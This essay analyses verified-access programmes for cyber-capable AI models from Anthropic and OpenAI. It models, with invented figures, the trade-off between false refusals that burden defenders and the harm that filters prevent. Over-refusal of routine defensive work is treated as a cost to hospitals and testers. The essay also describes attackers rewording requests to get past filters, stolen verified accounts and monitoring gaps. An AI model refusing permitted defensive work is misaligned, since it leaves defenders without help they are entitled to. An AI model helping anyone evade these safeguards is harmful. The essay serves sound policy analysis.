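Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is shorter than the wait techtipsy complained about, but still slow for an emergency. A hospital that first applied after discovering an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could lose two days even if Anthropic met its target. Red Team Access reviews have a two-week target and currently take longer because of high demand.

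The providers' best answer is that teams can apply before they need access. Waiting then does very little harm to a prepared team. It does more harm to a team that has never had a request refused and doesn't know the programmes exist, or one that learns of them during an attack, as OpenCode seems to have done before it moved to Daybreak Blue. While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it also gives the applicant any lower tier it qualifies for.

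A wrong rejection can keep a defender out for longer than the wait for a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI's verification allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff could not overrule or explain a result, so an honest defender who failed because of a bad photograph would have had little recourse.

OpenAI also checks individuals' government identity documents, along with signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This burdens researchers who publish under a pseudonym and don't want an AI company or its contractor to hold their identity documents. But these documents are harder to fake than a claim in a prompt, because an impostor needs money and skill to present a passport and a matching face.

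Applying early does less to solve the problem of data retention. A hospital's logs may contain patients' details as well as passwords, and the hospital may have promised never to leave copies with a supplier. Techtipsy's complaint that applicants must give up their data-retention exemptions is now partly out of date, since organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until that option is available, a hospital without an exemption can be approved for incident response but still be unable to submit evidence from its own incident.

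OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak, so approval for one doesn't include the other. When a project uses GPT-6 Cyber without data retention, OpenAI generally requires another form of safety processing.

### Who stays outside

Individuals can get Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but not the tiers meant for penetration testing. This leaves out freelance testers, whose main work Anthropic deliberately blocks for ordinary users.

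Security firms can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access, and established ones can often show they are legitimate with a single document, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a document needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. These are reasonable signs of a genuine business, but a skilled tester with a new firm probably has to wait until its registration is a year old, unless the firm is publicly credited with finding a vulnerability before then.

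Even an approved firm can't immediately use the model for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service, which takes about another week, and the firm's own staff have to operate the model. OpenAI doesn't allow ordinary Daybreak members to offer services to customers and sends firms that want to do so to a partner programme.

Both companies offer results without direct model access to organizations that can't qualify for it or have no security staff. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. If a product runs Mythos in the background and shows the customer only a list of patches, the customer has no way to ask for an exploit.

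OpenAI does the same through security providers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the models stay with the approved partner. One partner, SentinelOne, uses them to help its experts analyse malware and evidence of break-ins, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. If the hospital already pays for that service, SentinelOne could examine the strange script without the hospital having to apply for access.

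Anthropic's scanning product is probably the most useful route for a hospital without a security team, which couldn't do much with an unrestricted model anyway. It is less useful to a capable responder whose question the product's designers didn't foresee. Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because a list of flaws in a popular open-source program is valuable to an attacker even if the product never writes an exploit. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to check when anyone can copy the code.

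Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply as individuals. Anthropic also offers their projects free scans and has set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure such software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. Scans and credits help with cost, but volunteers still have to find time to deal with what the model reports.

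Access also depends on location. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists countries that the Financial Times named as joining Glasswing in June. All were in Europe or Asia or belonged to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. None was in Africa or Latin America, though the list may have been incomplete. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is tightening its rules for high-risk organizations and jurisdictions.

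A provider has reason to worry about granting verified access in a country where the government can order companies to hand over their accounts. But hospitals there face the same criminals as hospitals elsewhere, and nothing they write in an application can change their government's conduct. An open-weight model may be the only capable model they can use without the restrictions.

### Depending on someone else's decision

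Verified access also gives AI companies power over the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away may lose customers to an approved rival whose staff are no better.

OpenAI has said it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to approve as many legitimate defenders as it can. But it still decides who counts as legitimate, which models each tier includes and when the rules change. It also tells customers that a contract doesn't guarantee access.

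The US government helps review every organization for Anthropic's Specialized tier. A European grid operator that wants to use this tier to test its control systems therefore depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company. The June 2026 suspension showed the risk of this dependence, since approved organizations lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

Large institutions are accepting this dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in a month. A team can protect itself by getting approval from both companies and keeping an open-weight model ready. But that means two applications, two sets of rules and a third system to maintain, which NATO can manage much more easily than a hospital.

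### A verified account is worth stealing

OpenAI requires individual members to protect their verified accounts with a physical security key, because a thief who takes over an account also gets its looser restrictions. The rule took effect on September 1, 2026, but existing members had until October 1. Yubico (2026), which makes these keys, sells a two-key set for OpenAI users, but members can use any compatible key.

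The key holds a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief can't guess it or collect it with a fake login page. OpenAI also turns off passwords, codes sent by text message, and ordinary recovery by email, since any of these could let a thief in without the key. But an honest user who loses every key and every recovery code may lose the account for good, and a responder who left her key at home can't start work.

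A hardware key protects the login, but malware on the responder's computer may be able to use a session she has already opened. The risk is greater during a break-in, when the intruder may control machines on the same network. By default, OpenAI accepts programs' requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has registered, which makes stolen credentials harder to use elsewhere. Neither measure stops an employee who misuses the access, because she has a valid key and a registered address.

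Anthropic's rules put more emphasis on API keys. A seven-day expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. In the ShinyHunters case, the thieves used one for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that time by at least two-thirds, unless they could steal the replacements too. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow such keys and will require a sign-in method that resists phishing.

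Admitting more defenders removes more of the burden, but it also gives thieves more accounts to try. The roughly 200 Glasswing organizations are moving to the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions. Each can have up to 25 users, so the tier could have about 5,000 people in it. If one in a thousand of them lost control of an account each year (an invented rate), thieves would take over about five accounts a year.

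In August, OpenAI said that a technical issue had affected its verification of some individual Daybreak Blue members. It withdrew their access, apologized and told them to apply again. Its notice doesn't explain the fault or report any misuse. If the fault let in people who should have failed verification, they had access under the looser restrictions until OpenAI noticed. Withdrawing access also cut off any honest defenders among the affected members.

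Anthropic's misuse report also describes attackers trying to gain access through such programmes. Published cases are a poor guide to how often they succeed, because a careful attacker with a stolen account would keep requests close to the owner's normal work, and the owner and provider might not notice.

### Whose burden gets lighter

Penetration testers at established firms stand to gain the most from approval, because it lets them get help with work that public models are designed to refuse. In OpenAI's test, a tester with Daybreak Red got answers to almost all attack-like requests, up from almost none without it. Freelance testers do the same work but get almost none of this benefit.

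For an in-house team at a well-run hospital, the benefit is probably large but less certain. Defense Access covers nearly everything such a team does, including the incident response and malware analysis that public models sometimes block by mistake. But neither company's announcement includes refusal rates for routine defensive work before and after approval, so approval could eliminate anywhere from a few of these refusals to nearly all of them.

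The total relief also depends on how many teams have access when they need it. In an invented example, 30% of defensive teams are approved in time, they send a typical share of the requests, and access eliminates 80% of their false refusals. False refusals across all defenders would then fall by 24%. Eliminating all of the approved teams' false refusals would raise the reduction to only 30%, while doubling the share of approved teams would raise it to 48%. In this example, a provider would help defenders more by approving more teams in advance than by further reducing false refusals for teams it has already approved.

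## Estimating the net effect of a restriction

Verified access reduces a filter's burden on defenders, but the filter's value also depends on how much harm it prevents. A rough calculation can compare the two on the same scale if it covers one kind of task at a time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which lists forty-four ways AI may affect cyber conflict, concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI favours attack or defence. The effects of restrictions are probably too varied for a single answer as well.

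### Defenders' loss and prevented harm

The defenders' loss from a restriction is

D = n_d × b_d × v_d × (1 − s_d)

where n_d is the number of requests defenders make, b_d is the share the restriction blocks, v_d is the worth of an answer, and s_d is the share of that worth a substitute still gives. If an open-weight model does the job equally well, s_d is 1 and the defenders lose nothing.

The harm prevented is

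A = n_a × b_a × v_a × (1 − s_a)

where v_a is the harm an answer would let an attacker do, and s_a is the share of that harm the attacker can do with a substitute. The term b_a covers only requests that stay blocked after the attacker has tried to get round the restriction, so it can be far lower than the refusal rate. In the earlier example of ten attempts against an 80% refusal rate, b_a is only about 0.11.

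The restriction helps on balance when A exceeds D. Both must be in the same unit, such as dollars of expected damage. Suppose one answer saves a hospital's responder five hours of work at $100 an hour, so v_d is $500. Suppose another answer raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack costs its victim $500,000, so v_a is $10,000, which is 20 times v_d.

### Two invented examples

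All the figures in this table are invented. One unit is the worth of one answer to a defender's question about a log.

| | Log analysis | Exploits for unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' requests (n_d) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share blocked (b_d) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worth of an answer (v_d) | 1 | 5 |
| Share a substitute gives (s_d) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Defenders' loss (D) | 200 | 2,700 |
| Attackers' requests (n_a) | 100 | 100 |
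| Share still blocked (b_a) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Harm from an answer (v_a) | 20 | 200 |
| Share a substitute gives (s_a) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Harm prevented (A) | 30 | 12,600 |

The restriction on log analysis does more harm than good, even though defenders have a decent substitute and the filter blocks only a tenth of their requests. Attackers have an even better substitute, so blocking them achieves almost nothing. The restriction on exploits harms defenders more than ten times as much, but it is worth having because attackers can't easily replace what they lose.

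The second result depends on how good the attackers' substitute is. If s_a rises above 0.85 and nothing else changes, the restriction does more harm than good. If verified access cuts b_d from 0.9 to 0.2, D falls to 600, and the restriction remains worthwhile until s_a reaches about 0.97. A provider that approves more defenders can therefore justify its filter even when attackers have a better substitute.

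The critics' fourth premise, that attackers have good substitutes, helps their case only if attackers recover a larger share of the original's value from the substitutes than defenders do. If both sides recover the same share from the same substitute, the ratio of A to D doesn't change. In the exploit example, A remains four times D however good the substitute is, though both shrink towards zero as it improves.

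The filter may be too strict even when A exceeds D. Suppose the provider loosens the exploit filter so that b_d falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and b_a falls from 0.9 to 0.85. The harm prevented falls by 700, but the defenders' loss falls by 1,200, so the looser filter is better by 500.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

Researchers have measured b_d better than the other quantities in the estimate. The Scale AI study and OpenAI's completion rates both give estimates of it, though for different models and kinds of request.

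Measurements of b_a are harder to use. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5 on browser exploits, nobody tried to hide what they were doing, and Cisco Talos didn't count how many requests were refused for the attackers it studied.

Capability tests give some idea of s_a. In the V8 test, GLM-5.3 built 50 exploits and Mythos Preview built 56. If an attacker could have built none without AI, s_a for this task would be about 0.89, high enough to reverse the result in the exploit example. This estimate is limited because the flaws were already known and Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model. The test is even weaker evidence for s_d, because defenders are often slower to start using a substitute like GLM-5.3.

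Providers could count the requests they receive for each kind of task, but they can't reliably divide them into n_d and n_a. They need the filter largely because they can't reliably tell defenders' requests from attackers'.

The value of an answer is the least certain input, especially for attackers, because a few disasters can dominate the average. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) puts the damage from NotPetya, Russian malware that spread worldwide in 2017, at over $10 billion. If one answer in 100,000 led to an attack on that scale, the average harm per answer would rise by $100,000. A year of records without such an attack couldn't rule out that rate. Answers to defenders can also have rare, large benefits, since one that leads to a fix in widely used software may protect millions of computers.

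Errors in the inputs also multiply. In the exploit example, the restriction is still worthwhile if only one of n_a, b_a or v_a is halved, but halving all three reduces the harm prevented to 1,575, well below the defenders' loss. So little is known about these inputs that an error of a factor of two in each would not be surprising.

### Marginal risk and differential access

The factor (1 − s_a) is a simple version of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology. In its six-step framework, an analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions. The paper applies these steps to seven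 earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six.

Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open-weight models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had used such models successfully for this purpose. That judgement is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. Critics of restrictions say hospitals with ordinary accounts have lost that advantage.

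Their framework mostly concerns the A side of the calculation. They acknowledge that it has no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added risk, and that it leaves out what people lose when a developer doesn't release one. A provider that set its filters by marginal risk alone could therefore block a task where the model helps attackers slightly but defenders greatly.

More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model will eventually do, partly because people can train it further. It recommends that developers set triggers for reassessing the change in risk. Providers could set similar triggers for filters, recalculating s_a whenever a much better open-weight model comes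 out.

Research on differential access deals more with defenders' losses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines differential access as shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. It describes three approaches, which are promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the riskiest to all but a few defenders. It warns that denying a capability to all defenders creates an "offensive overhang", in which organizations grow more vulnerable to adversaries who have obtained similar capabilities elsewhere. It suggests promoting access when open models already match a developer's model. This agrees with the formula, since A is then close to zero.

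*Asymmetry by Design* also recommends that developers consider how critical each defender is and how safely it can use the model. Choosing well can make a large difference. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 exploit requests come from people who maintain widely used software, and that an answer is worth 32 units to them and 2 units to everyone else, so the average is still 5. Unblocking only the maintainers would remove 64% of the defenders' loss while approving a tenth of the requests. The hospital would still be blocked, but it would benefit when the maintainers fixed the software it uses.

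### Why a substitute may be worth more to attackers

Two arguments by Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, help explain why s_a might be higher than s_d, though he doesn't study AI companies' filters specifically.

One concerns the cost of running AI models. Ordinary security software costs little to run, so a company can use it everywhere. The strongest AI models cost more to run, and often do better the longer they work. A defender has to protect every system, but an attacker can pick a few. If a thorough search of one program costs $1,000 (an invented price), a company needs $500,000 to search its 500 programs, while an attacker who picks five needs $5,000. An unrestricted model would then be more useful to the attacker, although both pay the same price per search. Withers notes that the price of a given level of ability has been falling at least tenfold a year,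 but the newest abilities remain expensive.

Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* tries to put current prices on this argument. It compares the 28 cents spent solving one attack task with an open-weight model to the roughly $35,000 needed to run one unit of Microsoft's Security Copilot for a year. This is not a useful estimate of the gap between attackers' and defenders' costs, because a break-in involves many tasks and failed attempts, and a year of a commercial service covers far more than one task. Tech Trenches concedes that the two prices measure different things.

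Defenders also need a more reliable model than attackers do. Withers points out that an attacker can often tolerate failures because the successes are so profitable, so a downloaded agent that works 60% of the time may be good enough for a criminal but not for a hospital.

A restriction may also hinder attackers less than defenders, even if both switch to the same substitute, because attackers may need to find fewer flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, a restricted model finds all of them, and the substitute has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. A defender using the substitute finds five on average, so s_d is about 0.5. An attacker who needs only one flaw will find at least one 99.9% of the time, so s_a is almost 1.

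A defender who searches first and fixes the flaws they find can leave fewer for the attacker. If the substitute model finds the same five flaws every time, fixing them leaves nothing for an attacker using that model to find. If each search finds a different selection of flaws, the attacker still has about a 94% chance of finding one the defender missed. Withers asks whether the strongest models find everything that weaker ones do. If they don't, even an approved defender with the best model can miss flaws that an attacker finds with a weaker one.

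Withers nevertheless thinks AI tends to favour defenders for now. He says he gives more space to the possibility that it will help attackers more because that would be so disruptive, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. He also warns that regulation could hold back defensive uses whose benefits outweigh their risks, and calls for evaluations that account for the net effect on attack and defence.

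### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas treat a request as either answered or blocked, which leaves out delay. Spending three hours rewording a request before getting an answer sets a responder back, perhaps seriously if the intruder is still active, but it matters very little to an attacker planning next month's campaign.

Substitutes also improve. Suppose that in the exploit example s_a starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 a month. The restriction stops helping after 5.5 months if defenders never adopt the better substitutes, or after about 6.3 months if s_d rises by 0.05 a month. Because open-weight models are several months behind, a calculation made when a model is released may soon be out of date.

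Detection can change the result more. The formulas assume that, without the restriction, the hosted model would answer everyone and never catch anyone. But a provider without a filter could still monitor its users and close accounts. Suppose that monitoring would prevent 25% of the harm attackers would otherwise do, and that attackers blocked by a filter move to an unmonitored private model. In the exploit example, the filter then prevents 45% of the harm instead of 70%, and A falls from 12,600 to 8,100. The restriction stops being worthwhile when s_a passes 0.6. Above 0.75, A becomes negative because the filter moves attackers from a monitored model to an unmonitored one that is almost as good.

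This is the clearest way for a restriction to help attackers outright, as the critics claim it does. But it only works if attackers use a monitored model when they could have used a private one, and many of the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs seem to have used private models.

Deterrence works in the other direction, because an attacker who expects to be refused or caught may never send a request and so isn't counted in n_a. If a filter deterred every attacker, the estimate would show no benefit from it. Defenders can also go uncounted if a security team stops asking questions because it fears losing its account.

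### What attack statistics can show

The available national and worldwide statistics are not enough to determine whether restrictions are hurting defenders badly. If they were, more attacks should succeed, so counting successful attacks might seem to avoid the need for so many uncertain inputs.

The number of published vulnerabilities has risen. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for 2025, and said researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 97,664 for mid-November. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of these flaws, or about 0.5%.

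A published flaw is often a success for defenders, because somebody reported it and the software's maker can fix it. If providers removed their filters, the number of published flaws might rise because defenders found more of them, because attackers' discoveries became public, or both. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other reasons the number has grown, such as organizations clearing backlogs of old reports and developers publishing more security notices. It cautions that more vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk.

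The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a closer measure of actual harm. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's figure for the share of published flaws that are exploited has stayed at about 1.4%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. The exploited share therefore fell even though attackers were using more flaws. It had been 2.7% in late 2023.

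Garrity calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited by the number published in the same period. Some of the exploited flaws may have been published years earlier, so the figure also doesn't show what share of this year's flaws attackers will eventually use. He says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in each of the two previous years, but the median time between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. A reader could cite the first figure to argue that things were stable, or the second to argue that they were getting worse.

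Other counts differ far more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to The Record. VulnCheck found more than three times as many in six months. The two organizations evidently count different things, so comparing Google's figure for one year with VulnCheck's for another would be meaningless.

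Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws. One was a flaw in software from BeyondTrust that an autonomous AI agent had found for researchers. Within four days of its disclosure, a group of attackers was using it, and five more groups followed within the week. This flaw adds one to both the count of discoveries and the count of exploited flaws, but neither shows whether the attackers used AI, which model they used, or whether a filter delayed them or the people installing the fix.

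Even perfect records of attacks wouldn't show what would have happened without restrictions. If exploitation rises by 10%, it might have risen by 30% or by 5% without them. Providers tightened their filters as they released stronger models, and open-weight models improved in the same months, so a comparison of 2025 with 2026 can't separate the effects of these three changes. The suspension of Fable 5 in June doesn't help much, because it was too short to show up in counts that lag by months, and attackers and defenders lost access to the model at the same time.

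These statistics also omit the many attacks that don't exploit a software flaw. For example, VulnCheck's list would not include an attack in which a criminal uses a hosted model to write convincing messages and then logs in with a stolen password.

### Experiments that would narrow the estimate

A provider could measure defenders' losses directly by loosening a filter in stages. It might unblock 500 randomly chosen hospitals first and another 500 three months later, then compare how quickly the two groups contained break-ins and repaired flaws during those three months. If the first group took 20 days to repair a serious flaw and the second took 23, the restriction would be delaying the second group's repairs by about three days. That figure would include the effects of rewording, substitutes and delay, so the provider would not have to estimate them separately. It would miss benefits that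 reach both groups, such as a fix in shared software.

Nobody can ethically run the same experiment on real attackers, but professional testers can stand in for them. Comparable teams could each try to break into the same 20 test systems. Suppose teams without AI break into 3, teams with the best open-weight model into 9, and teams with an unfiltered hosted model into 12. The open-weight model then adds 6 break-ins and the hosted model adds 9, so s_a is 6/9, or about 0.67. Other teams could spend a week trying to get past the filter on the hosted model, which would give a better estimate of b_a than a test in which nobody hides their purpose or tries again after being blocked.
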